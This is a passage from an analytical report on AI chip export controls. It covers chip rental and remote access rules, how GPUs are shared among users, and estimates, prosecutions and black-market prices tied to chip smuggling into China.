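The commercial objection holds only if Beijing's plans depend on what Washington does, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for a shortage of computing power but do not appear to have altered China's drive to produce its own AI technology. Tan notes that Beijing has been requiring technology companies to use more domestic chips and was lukewarm about the H200 offer. If China means to replace American chips whatever Washington does, selling to it will win little loyalty. Withholding chips could still speed up the replacement, though, by giving Chinese manufacturers customers who have no other supplier.

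Exclusion can also bring retaliation, because China controls goods that other countries need. When the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths, partly because of American tariffs. The two governments later suspended these measures for a year. According to Tan, China still makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers rely on.

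Nvidia's commercial interests do not always favour open access. In November 2026 the company reportedly told data-centre customers that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes a complaint from the foreign cloud business: "It will definitely hurt business." Nvidia more consistently opposes building remote disabling mechanisms into its chips. It argues that hackers and hostile states could also find a way to use them, endangering everyone who relies on the chips.

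Other countries object to American officials deciding what happens in data centres on their soil. Tan expects those countries to lose revenue and business relationships because of identity checks and limits on use, and notes that Biden's chip controls angered allies as well as adversaries. The November 2026 rule gives them another reason to object. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and certain reports are filed. An Indonesian company may therefore need permission to receive chips that an American-owned competitor in Indonesia can install without it. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

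The advantages RAND sees in renting are reasons for alarm for a government that depends on foreign providers. A provider that can shut off a Chinese military contractor in minutes could do the same to a Brazilian ministry if Washington ordered it to. Chips in the ministry's own building would at least keep working after a quarrel. Such a government might pay more for chips it could own, or for Chinese chips, even if it planned nothing the United States would oppose. Heim, Fist and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They warn that oversight by providers could make it harder for American companies to sell to foreign public bodies, and that AI work will move to less strict countries unless many governments adopt the scheme. Chinese manufacturers would be the obvious alternative suppliers, although Tan reports that they currently have very few AI chips to spare for export.

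The remaining objection is that the person or company operating the controls could abuse them, even if every country agreed on the rules. Besides repression and regulatory capture, Heim and colleagues, in their summary of the 2024 paper, warn of corrupt or power-seeking officials, and of leaks of private information when more people can see it. They conclude that "some things are better ungoverned". They propose safeguards such as exempting small users, allowing people to challenge decisions in court, protecting whistleblowers and publishing reports on how officials use their powers.

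Providers may have their own motives for turning a customer away. Several of the largest develop AI models themselves or have close ties to a company that does, as Microsoft does with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, so a provider that restricts a developer's computing could be restricting a competitor. Heim, Fist and colleagues mention that American and British competition authorities were already looking into such relationships, but they expect their own proposal to affect competition only to a limited extent because it would apply to so few companies.

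On privacy, Heim and Egan reply that providers can meter customers from billing records, without looking at their work. That is a good answer if a government only wants to limit how much computing someone gets, but much less helpful if it wants to know what the computing was for. Heim, Fist and colleagues acknowledge that providers cannot currently verify details such as the type of training data without direct access to the customer's code and data. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that such access raises serious problems under the US Constitution's protections for speech and against unreasonable searches, particularly if the government forces providers to build ways to decrypt what customers store. A government that wants to make finer distinctions between permitted and forbidden uses will need to see more of what customers are doing.

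### Where the views part

Some of these disagreements are about facts. If providers can reliably identify a customer and stop a training run before it finishes, Heim and Egan have a good reason to leave most rentals open. If shell companies can rent unnoticed, or foreign providers have no reason to check who their customers are, the lawmakers are right to call renting a loophole. Which side is right also depends on how much a customer still needs the chips once it has a trained model. The commercial objection depends on whether refusing chips to China makes China's own chip industry grow faster than it otherwise would, and on whether foreign data centres could find enough chips elsewhere.

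Better evidence would not settle every disagreement about chip rental. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that restricting remote access means managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time, whereas export officials used to concentrate on individual shipments. It sees trade-offs between security, innovation, competitiveness and American credibility. Two people could agree that a restriction would delay Chinese developers by a year but disagree about whether the delay was worth the lost sales. They could also agree that providers can cut off any customer within minutes but disagree about whether Washington should have that power over companies in Indonesia. An intelligence officer may value rented chips because someone other than the customer can see what the chips are doing, and the customer may distrust them for the same reason.

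## How many users one chip can serve

A data-centre chip can run programs for several customers in turn or generate answers for dozens of people at once. The case for withholding chips depends on their being rival, but that doesn't mean each chip can serve only one user at a time. The more users each chip can serve, the more a few smuggled chips would weaken export controls.

### Taking turns

The simplest method is time-slicing, in which programs take turns using the whole chip. Nvidia's GPUs do this by default when several programs are running. Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Berth*, measured turns of about 2 milliseconds on an A100, an older data-centre chip. The chip moves on early if a program runs out of work, and each switch takes about 0.2 milliseconds. Because the turns are so short, each user seems to have a slower chip to themselves.

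Any number of programs can share a chip by taking turns, and each gets an equal share of the time, according to Nvidia's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, a guide for data-centre administrators. Ten busy programs therefore get about a tenth of the chip's time each. The programs must all fit in the chip's memory at once, because their data stays there between turns. Schieffer, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* that each program takes up about 600 megabytes before it does any work.

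Equal turns work badly when some users need fast answers. Khodabandehlou's team gave an image-recognition model 15 milliseconds to answer each request, and sent requests at only 30% of the rate the chip could handle. The model answered 97.3% of them in time when it had the chip to itself, but 64.9% when it shared the chip with a training job.

The team's own system, Berth, gives requests priority by holding back the training job's work whenever a request is in progress. Across 31 test scenarios, it met 95.8% of deadlines on average, compared with 97.9% when each service had the chip to itself, while the background jobs ran at 48% of their normal speed. The requests needed only 38% of the chip's time on average, so the background jobs were using time when the chip would otherwise have been idle. When two training jobs ran in the background of one scenario, each ran at only 18% or 19% of its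 normal speed.

### Splitting the chip

Partitioning lets several users each run programs on their own part of a chip at the same time, instead of taking turns on the whole chip as in time-slicing. Nvidia's version, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), splits a chip into as many as seven parts, each with its own compute units and memory. A program that runs out of memory in one part cannot crash a program in another. Nvidia has kept the limit of seven for its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Google Cloud's *Running multi-instance GPUs* lists the H200 and two Blackwell chips among those customers can use in parts.

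The smallest partition of an H200 has a seventh of the compute units and an eighth of the memory, about 18 gigabytes, according to Nvidia's *Supported MIG Profiles*. Seven users with small models can therefore share the chip, but none of the seven partitions could hold a model with 70 gigabytes of weights. An administrator could instead make two partitions of 71 gigabytes, but those weights would nearly fill either one.

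Partitioning also wastes some of the chip. When Schieffer's team split a 96-gigabyte version of Nvidia's H100 into seven parts, 15% of the compute units and nearly a fifth of the memory were left unassigned. A user with an idle part cannot lend it to another user, and the administrator cannot resize the parts while programs are running.

Even so, sharing can get more work out of a chip. Schieffer and colleagues ran seven copies of a program at once on a partitioned chip and compared this with running them one after another on the whole chip. Across a range of scientific and AI programs, sharing completed about 1.4 times as much work on average in the same time. The largest gains, 2.4 and 2.5 times as much work, came from a fluid-dynamics program and a database search tool, which used only 10% to 14% of the chip's compute capacity when they ran alone. Two programs that already used about 60%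 of the capacity completed up to 5% less work when sharing, because they left little capacity idle.

The parts of a partitioned chip still share its power supply. Training one small language model alone on the chip drew between 500 and 650 watts, below the 700-watt limit. Running seven such training jobs together exceeded the limit, and the chip slowed down.

Nvidia also offers a looser arrangement called the Multi-Process Service (MPS), which divides the compute units among programs but leaves them to share the memory. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that competition for memory often causes unpredictable delays. A fatal error in one program also stops the others running at the time, so Schieffer and colleagues consider MPS unsuitable for sharing a chip among different users.

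Nvidia compared partitioning with time-slicing in *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads*, using a voice assistant that served up to 50 people at once. The assistant's language model had an A100 to itself, while two small speech models shared another. With partitioning, the system handled about 1.00 requests a second per chip, compared with 0.76 with time-slicing. Time-slicing produced speech faster, taking 145 milliseconds instead of 168, probably because a busy program could use the whole chip while the other was idle.

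### Answering many people in one pass

Language models let users share a chip more thoroughly. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and uses them to calculate the next token. If the chip is serving only one user, it spends most of the step waiting for the weights to arrive. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that an H100 serving one user with 16-bit weights can use only about 1/295 of its arithmetic speed.

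Batching uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. The provider groups requests for the same model, and the chip reads the weights once per step to calculate a new token for every request in the group. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to filling many orders with one trip to a warehouse. Users don't have to take turns, and in a moderately sized group each gets tokens about as fast as they would alone.

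Each user has their own context, which consists of their question, any documents they supplied and the answer so far. To avoid repeating calculations, the chip keeps a key-value (KV) cache of intermediate results for every token in the context, and it reads them all back at every step. One user's cache is generally no help in answering another, so each new user takes up more memory and adds to the data the chip must read.

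### A worked example

Suppose a provider loads a model with 70 billion weights onto one H200. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, the model takes up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia lists the chip with 141 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Reading the weights therefore takes about 14.6 milliseconds, so the chip can complete at most 69 steps a second. A single user would get up to 69 tokens a second. If 64 people with very short contexts used the model together, each could still get 69, and the chip would produce up to about 4,400 in total.

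As their conversations grow, the stored context eventually fills the other 71 gigabytes. The chip then reads 141 gigabytes at each step instead of 70, which takes about 29.4 milliseconds. It completes 34 steps a second, and total output falls by half to about 2,200 tokens a second. This is the crowding of a club good, although here longer conversations can cause it without any new members.

Singh's figures show how long those conversations would be. Llama 3 70B, a model of this size whose weights Meta has published, needs 327,680 bytes of stored context per token at 16 bits. At that rate, 71 gigabytes holds about 217,000 tokens, or 3,400 for each of the 64 users. It could instead hold 216 users with 1,000 tokens each, or only one user with 128,000 tokens, which take up 42 gigabytes.

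| Users at once | Context per user | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very short | 70 GB | 69 | 69 |
| 64 | Very short | 70 GB | 69 | 4,400 |
| 64 | 3,400 tokens | 141 GB | 34 | 2,200 |
| 216 | 1,000 tokens | 141 GB | 34 | 7,400 |
| 1 | 128,000 tokens | 112 GB | 43 | 43 |

Even users with almost no context cannot join indefinitely, because each one adds arithmetic. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives a formula for the batch size at which the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights:

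b* = p × C / (2 × B)

Here p is the number of bytes per weight, C is the chip's speed in operations per second, and B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. The 2 counts the one multiplication and one addition that each weight requires per token. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives the chip's 8-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second, which makes b* about 206. Until the chip has that many users, adding one with a very short context doesn't slow the others down. After that, each new user slows everyone down, and the total stays at about 14,100 tokens a second.

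Real chips do not reach these speeds. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) measured models with 7 to 8 billion weights serving one user at a time and found that an H100 reached only 19% to 31% of the speed its memory allowed. Part of the shortfall came from the time the host computer took to launch each small piece of work. The shortfall would probably be smaller for a 70-gigabyte model, because each step requires reading much more data from memory.

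The batch sizes in the example are more realistic. In Nvidia's test of a 70-billion-weight model with inputs of about 2,000 tokens, an H200 ran 32 requests at once, while an H100, which has a little over half the memory, ran eight.

Better software and model design can considerably increase the number of users by reducing how much of the chip each one needs, though the chip remains as rival as before. Singh reports that older systems wasted 60% to 80% of the memory they set aside for context, and that allocating it in small blocks cut the waste to under 4%. If many requests begin with the same instructions, the chip can store that part of the context once for everyone. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, needs only about a fifth as much memory per token of context as Llama 3 70B. With memory use that low, the 64 users in the example could have about 16,000 tokens each.

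A batch of 64 can also serve many more than 64 customers, since most people spend far more time reading and thinking than waiting for a model. At 2,200 tokens a second, the chip could write about 190 million tokens a day. If each customer asked for 20 answers of 500 tokens a day, it could serve about 19,000 people. This estimate ignores the work of processing their questions and assumes that requests arrive evenly through the day and night. A software agent that worked without a break would occupy one of the 64 places all day and use as much of the chip as nearly 300 of those customers.

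### Pooling rarely used models

Batching works only for people using the same model. A company that offers hundreds of models needs to keep each one's weights in a chip's memory, even if hardly anyone is using it. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the cloud business of the Chinese company Alibaba, 94% of the 779 models studied received only 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 chips. In slides about the work, Xiang and colleagues calculate that each of these chips was answering about 0.12 requests a second, and estimate that a chip serving one popular model could answer more than two.

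A provider can keep several models on one chip, but usually only two or three fit. It can also load a model when a request arrives and remove it once the answer is complete. This saves less than one might expect, because answers take a long time to write. Xiang and colleagues give a formula for the average number of models that are busy at any moment:

E[m] = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

With M = 100 models, λ = 0.037 requests a second for each model (about one every 27 seconds) and an average of T = 16.79 seconds to answer a request, about 47 models are busy at once. If every busy model needs its own chip, the provider needs 47 chips to handle fewer than four requests a second.

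Alibaba's pooling system, Aegaeon, avoids this problem by switching models in the middle of an answer. A chip can generate tokens faster than a user needs them, so it can get ahead on one answer, then switch to another model's users until the first user needs more. This is practical only if switching is quick. The researchers cut switching time from tens of seconds to less than one second, partly by keeping weights ready in the host computer's memory.

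Xiang and colleagues tested Aegaeon on 16 Nvidia H800 chips, using six to process questions and ten to generate answers. It could serve 70 models, each receiving a request every ten seconds on average, while delivering at least 90% of tokens on time. They describe this as seven models per chip, counting only the ten chips that generated answers, but the average across all 16 is a little more than four.

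The result also depended on users being patient. Aegaeon had 10 seconds to produce the first token of an answer and a tenth of a second for each token after that. When the researchers cut both limits to a fifth of those values, Aegaeon no longer did better than a competing system that kept at most two models on each chip.

Alibaba then used Aegaeon to serve 47 models to real customers. These models had previously occupied 1,192 Nvidia H20 chips, and with Aegaeon they needed 213, a reduction of 82%. Over a 70-hour period, the chips were busy 48% of the time on average, compared with 13% to 34% before. The researchers observed no service interruptions or missed speed targets.

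Other deployments may not see the same reduction, because each of these models received only about one request every 27 seconds on average. Nineteen of them needed four chips per copy and the other 28 needed one, so a single copy of every model would have required 104 chips. The original 1,192 must therefore have included a great deal of spare capacity, much of which became unnecessary once the models could share it. Chips running popular models generally have less idle time to reclaim. If Alibaba made the same saving on all the chips that held rarely used models, it would free about 4,400 chips, or 15% of the 30,000.

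Pooling still helps a company that export controls have left short of chips, because it adds capacity without smuggling or renting. But pooling can only fill idle time, so a company whose chips are already busy 48% of the time can at most roughly double the work they do.

### Why large training runs share badly

A provider can easily divide its chips among customers because the customers' requests are small and independent. A large training run, however, is a single job spread across thousands of chips. Each chip works on its own portion of the data or the model, and the chips frequently combine their results to update the weights before they continue. If another customer's work delays one chip, the rest have to wait for it.

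Training also leaves less idle capacity to share. When a chip generates an answer for one person, it reads all the weights to produce a single token. During training, it processes thousands of tokens together and uses each weight many times per read, so the developer's own batch of data leaves little capacity for anyone else's. Training also takes up much of the memory, because the chip has to store both the weights and the results needed to adjust them.

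A small training job can share a chip if nobody needs the results quickly. Khodabandehlou and colleagues ran one on the same chip as several language-model services, and it trained at 17% to 38% of its normal speed. A developer paying for a whole cluster probably wouldn't accept that slowdown.

Two developers could share the 48,000-chip cluster in Heim and Egan's estimate by taking turns, but one would have to wait for the other's 60-day training run to finish. If they split the chips equally instead, each run would take about 120 days. Either way, the cluster takes 120 days to train two models.

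In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well it did. Generating these attempts is much like answering customers, so it can share chips with that work more easily than other parts of training can. *ROSE* (2026) proposes generating them on chips that also serve customers. A developer could do this when customers are few, but it would have to give up some of that capacity when they returned.

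### What a count of chips measures

These methods let one chip serve more users by filling idle time, reading the weights once for everyone, or reducing what each user needs. The chip's capacity remains rival even when people share it.

Anyone who wants to measure a company's computing power must count physical chips, because one chip can appear to software as several. Nvidia's time-slicing guide shows how a machine with four GPUs can be set up to report 16 to the software that assigns work. A customer who asks for two of the 16 does not necessarily get twice as much computing as a customer who asks for one. The parts of a partitioned chip also appear to software as separate devices. Two providers with identical machines could report very different numbers of GPUs unless they agreed on what to count.

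An accurate count of a holder's chips, together with the performance of each chip, gives an upper limit on how much work the holder can do, but it is a poor guide to how many people the holder can serve. Alibaba served 47 models with 1,192 chips and later served the same models with 213. The H200 in the worked example could serve either one person with a very long document or 216 people with short questions.

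The number of people that the 2,000 smuggled chips in the earlier example could serve depends on what they are used for. If they were H200s running the 70-gigabyte model, with 64 people on each, they could serve 128,000 people at once, or about 38 million customers who each wanted 20 short answers a day. Larger models would reduce both numbers, since each copy may need several chips. Agents that run continuously would also reduce the number of customers, because 128,000 of them would use all the capacity.

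The same 2,000 chips would need almost four years to complete the training run that Heim and Egan described, because an H200 does arithmetic no faster than an H100. Limiting a company's chip supply therefore restricts its ability to train a frontier model much more than its ability to offer an existing one to the public. Officials who want to prevent the training can learn a good deal from counting the company's chips, but a few thousand chips may be enough for the company to offer a chatbot to its customers.

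## Keeping chips from buyers and taking them back

Export controls could still prevent a company from training a frontier model if it obtained only a few thousand chips illegally, but smuggling into China seems to have gone well beyond that. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) guessed that only hundreds, or possibly a few thousand, controlled AI chips would enter China in 2023. By the end of 2025, the total had probably reached the equivalent of several hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power.

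### Who can refuse along the way

Nvidia designs the chips, and a foundry, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes the processors. A packaging company then joins the processors to their memory. A server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo installs the chips in servers, which reach a data centre directly or through a distributor. Any of these companies can turn a customer away. The companies early in this chain are few and easy for officials to supervise, but they are the furthest from the people who will use the chips.

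The foundry loses little revenue by refusing a designer, because it has more orders than it can fill and another designer will take the space. CNAS (2026) quotes an executive at the chip designer Broadcom who said that TSMC was reaching the limits of its production capacity. A foundry's refusal can stop a Chinese company from having its own advanced chip made, but not from buying one of Nvidia's, because the foundry deals only with designers. US rules require foundries and packagers to presume that an advanced chip falls under the export controls unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a restricted country.

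Nvidia can refuse to supply a server builder or a data centre, and it sometimes checks where its chips have gone. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough that Nvidia staff had to visit to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI nevertheless includes the order's 2,400 chips in its list of diversions.

Server builders have many more customers to check. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes an August 2025 inspection in which Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a customer's site. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China.

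Some buyers never deal with a foreign seller. The Wire China reports that Hao Global, a Houston shell company, bought thousands of Nvidia chips from Lenovo. A sale between two companies in the United States is not an export, so the seller needs no export licence. Lennart Heim, one of the researchers who had argued that chips are easy to withhold, noted that this scheme ran through the country with the most active law enforcement, and asked how many others there were. *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, November 2026) describes a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

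*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes tighter control over the first sale of chips and the shipment that follows. The government would certify distributors, and only approved shippers could carry the chips, using digital documents that are harder to forge. This would make it more difficult to send chips abroad under a false description. It would help less when a shipment reaches the destination on its paperwork and the recipient then sends it on to China, as prosecutors say happened with Super Micro's servers.

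### After the first sale

A chip is small for its price. The cases that Epoch AI lists imply a price of about $25,000 for an H100, so $50 million buys only about 2,000. The smallest case involved six older chips that a college student handled.

An H100 works as well for its third owner as for its first, provided that the owner has electricity, cooling and software. The owner doesn't need Nvidia's permission to run it. Any company that goes bankrupt, upgrades its data centre or receives a good offer can therefore become a supplier.

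The number of possible second-hand suppliers is already very large. In a statement quoted in Newsio's *U.S. uncovers scheme to reroute Nvidia GPUs* (2025), Nvidia mentions "millions of controlled GPUs" in service at businesses, homes and schools, and promises to work with the government to prevent second-hand smuggling. Officials could in principle police first sales by watching a few companies, but to police resales they would have to watch everyone who owns a chip. The original seller cannot refuse a resale and can only threaten not to sell the owner any more chips.

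With TSMC already near capacity, a chip that goes to China illegally is also one that a lawful customer must wait for.

### Estimates of the number smuggled

No government publishes a count of smuggled chips, so researchers have to infer the number from dealers, court cases and news reports.

CNAS estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024 by multiplying the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Epoch AI gives the ranges as 38 to 150 sellers and roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each, the second being so wide because little is known about the typical seller. The estimate was about 140,000 chips, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine the controls significantly.

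Epoch AI used a similar method for chips on sale inside China and added a second one for chips leaving lawful supply chains. It counts in H100-equivalents, so that a newer chip which does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The second method starts from indictments and investigative reporting, which together allege the diversion of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, in 2024 and 2025. Some of these allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. Other smuggling has escaped notice altogether. The basic calculation is:

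chips smuggled = (chips alleged × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling detected

Two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the alleged total, and the study discounts both because the evidence on quantities is unclear. A simplified version of the calculation counts three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the chips in other cases, which leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents. If 80% of that is accurate, the figure falls to 152,000. If detectives and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000.

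The last step affects the estimate far more than the others. A detection rate of 10% would give an estimate of 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would give 190,000. These are close to the ends of the published range for this method, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from a rate that nobody has measured. Epoch AI chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, whose detection rates it puts at 25% and 33%. It assumes a higher rate than for some other illegal trade because catching a repeat offender also reveals the earlier shipments.

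The newsletter ChinaTalk has produced its own estimate, which extends the CNAS figure for 2024 into 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversions | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
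| Epoch AI, from dealers | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work, and so did the dealer half of the Epoch study. The combined range is also narrower than either of the two ranges behind it, partly because averaging two uncertain numbers tends to cancel out their extremes. This narrowing is reasonable if the errors are unrelated, but both methods rely on investigative reporting and probably count some of the same chips.

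Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. At the price of the servers in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods from elsewhere passing through a port, and not every server contains AI chips. Still, the gap is what one would expect if the larger estimates were right, and it covers only one route.

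### Prosecutions and seizures

American prosecutors have brought several large cases, and Taiwan has brought one. Most of the allegations have not yet gone to trial.

| Case | Goods involved | Reached China | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | About $2.5 billion of servers | Most, prosecutors allege | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | 1,776 chips, according to the plea deal | Owner and company have pleaded guilty |
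| Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million of servers | All, prosecutors allege | Owner arrested on 1 October |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips | 74 servers, prosecutors allege | Nine people indicted |

In March 2026, prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, over an alleged scheme, starting around October 2023, to send AI servers to China. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break the export laws and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The indictment accuses him of helping to set up dummy servers for a US government inspection in December 2025 and of lying to the inspector. His sentencing is due in September 2027. The co-founder denies the charges, and the company is not a defendant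 (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that Super Micro sold to an intermediary. Epoch AI found that the indictment specifies only $510 million of servers as having reached China, all in April and May 2025, although other passages say that most of the intermediary's purchases went there.

The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that agents seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash during the wider investigation into the Houston case. Hao Global and its owner had received a similar sum from China to help pay for the scheme. The owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 and faced up to ten years in prison.

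Even if the whole $50 million had been H100s, it would have been about 2,000 chips, or 0.3% of the central estimate of the number smugglers have delivered. The imbalance is similar in a smaller case in Tampa, Florida. The US Department of Justice's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* says the government is seeking the forfeiture of 50 H200s, while the Epoch study counts 400 older chips from the same case as diverted. Agents can seize chips from an American warehouse but have no comparable way to recover them from a data centre in China.

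Prosecution is also slow compared with the life of a chip. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of Earthmade Computer's owner in October 2026. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026) reports that the shipments took place in 2023 and 2024. RAND's researchers assume that companies replace their chips every three or four years. If the charges are true, the buyers may have had the servers for most of their useful life before anyone was arrested.

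These cases may do more to prevent future shipments than to recover chips already shipped. A server builder that has seen a rival's co-founder indicted has reason to check its own customers more carefully, and a smuggling network that has lost its main supplier must find another. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several large smuggling operations may reduce the flow of chips, but it isn't sure.

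### What a black-market price reveals

Smuggled chips sell in China for up to twice the manufacturer's price. The sales show that some chips get past export controls, and the markup shows that the controls still have an effect, since buyers in China would otherwise pay about the same as buyers elsewhere.

The mark-up varies between sellers. One sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million that would have cost around $50 million from the manufacturer. Another sold 4,800 chips for $230 million that were originally priced at $180 million, a mark-up of 28%. Epoch AI gives 1.5 to 2 times the original price as a general guide.

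The black-market premium limits computing power even when a buyer can find as many chips as it wants to pay for. If an H100 lawfully costs $25,000, a company with $100 million could buy 4,000 lawfully but only 2,000 to 2,700 on the black market. The controls would reduce its computing power by about a third to a half. A start-up might give up, whereas a large technology company or a military buyer might spend more.

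The premium that buyers pay for restricted chips also goes to smugglers. Stricter enforcement raises smugglers' risk and drives some of them out, which pushes up the price and makes smuggling more profitable for those who remain. A high price can therefore be a sign that officials are catching more shipments, but it can also draw more people into smuggling.

Prices respond to lawful supply too. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 to China. Over the next three months, according to *Financial Times* reporting used in the Epoch study, smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China, and Nvidia's far more powerful B200 was the most sought-after chip and was widely available. Black-market demand appeared to fall when the United States first lifted the restriction in July. Some smuggled chips had replaced ones that Chinese companies could previously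 buy openly.

*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. The increase came as Nvidia was limiting how much its data-centre customers could earn from China, so companies that had rented abroad may have turned to smuggled hardware. But chips were scarce everywhere in 2026, which may also have raised the price. Measuring how much the controls added would require the price of the same rack in the same month in a country without restrictions. The price also doesn't show how many racks were sold.

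### The state where the chips stand

Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China. A dealer there can advertise them, a buyer can sue if they don't arrive, and the police have no reason to seize the chips. Demsetz's remark about cars applies here, since a good stops being excludable if the state stops enforcing exclusion. The chip is still excludable, but Chinese law protects its new holder.

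American officials need another government's help to arrest people or seize goods abroad. Taiwan's prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026, but the former Super Micro sales manager whom the United States has charged lives in Taiwan and remains at large, according to EconoTimes. Without that help, Washington can still make future purchases difficult. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns in its November 2026 rule that foreign companies involved in evasion could be placed on the Entity List or under a temporary export ban. That is a serious threat to a data centre that needs new chips every year, but much less of one to a shell company that its owners can abandon.

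A state can also take chips from a lawful owner. If a host government seized an American-owned data centre, the company could enforce its property rights only as far as that government's courts allowed. It might manage to delete its software and its customers' weights over the network before it lost control, but the chips would still work for whoever ran the building next. Anyone who relies on a provider to exclude customers therefore also relies on the country where the provider keeps its hardware, whether it is an American provider in Malaysia or a Chinese provider in Brazil.

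An attacker who cannot take chips may still be able to destroy them, or make them useless by cutting off their electricity or cooling. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang include attacks on data centres among the steps a state might take to stop a rival's AI project. The attacker must be able to reach the building, but doesn't need legal authority or the holder's cooperation. Destroying a chip excludes everyone from using it, and its capacity is lost until a foundry makes a replacement. A model's weights would survive if the developer kept a copy elsewhere.

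An owner could protect itself against bombs by spreading its chips over several countries, but each host government could then seize the chips on its territory. Keeping them all at home reduces the risk of seizure but gives an attacker a single target.

### Whether it is enough to limit scale

Because chips are rival, supporters of export controls do not need to show that the controls stop every chip. In the earlier example, smugglers delivered 2% of the chips to a forbidden buyer. The real proportion may be similar, since the central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world's stock.

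Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's own stock, and more than half at the top of its range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including computing that Chinese companies use through Western cloud providers, which would make the smuggled share about a quarter. As a check, the author estimated how much computing Chinese companies need and got 2.8 million, but admits that this involved a good deal of guesswork. Smuggling therefore adds a lot to China's computing while taking little from everyone else. Which of these effects matters depends on whether the aim is to preserve a lead or to keep Chinese developers below some absolute level.

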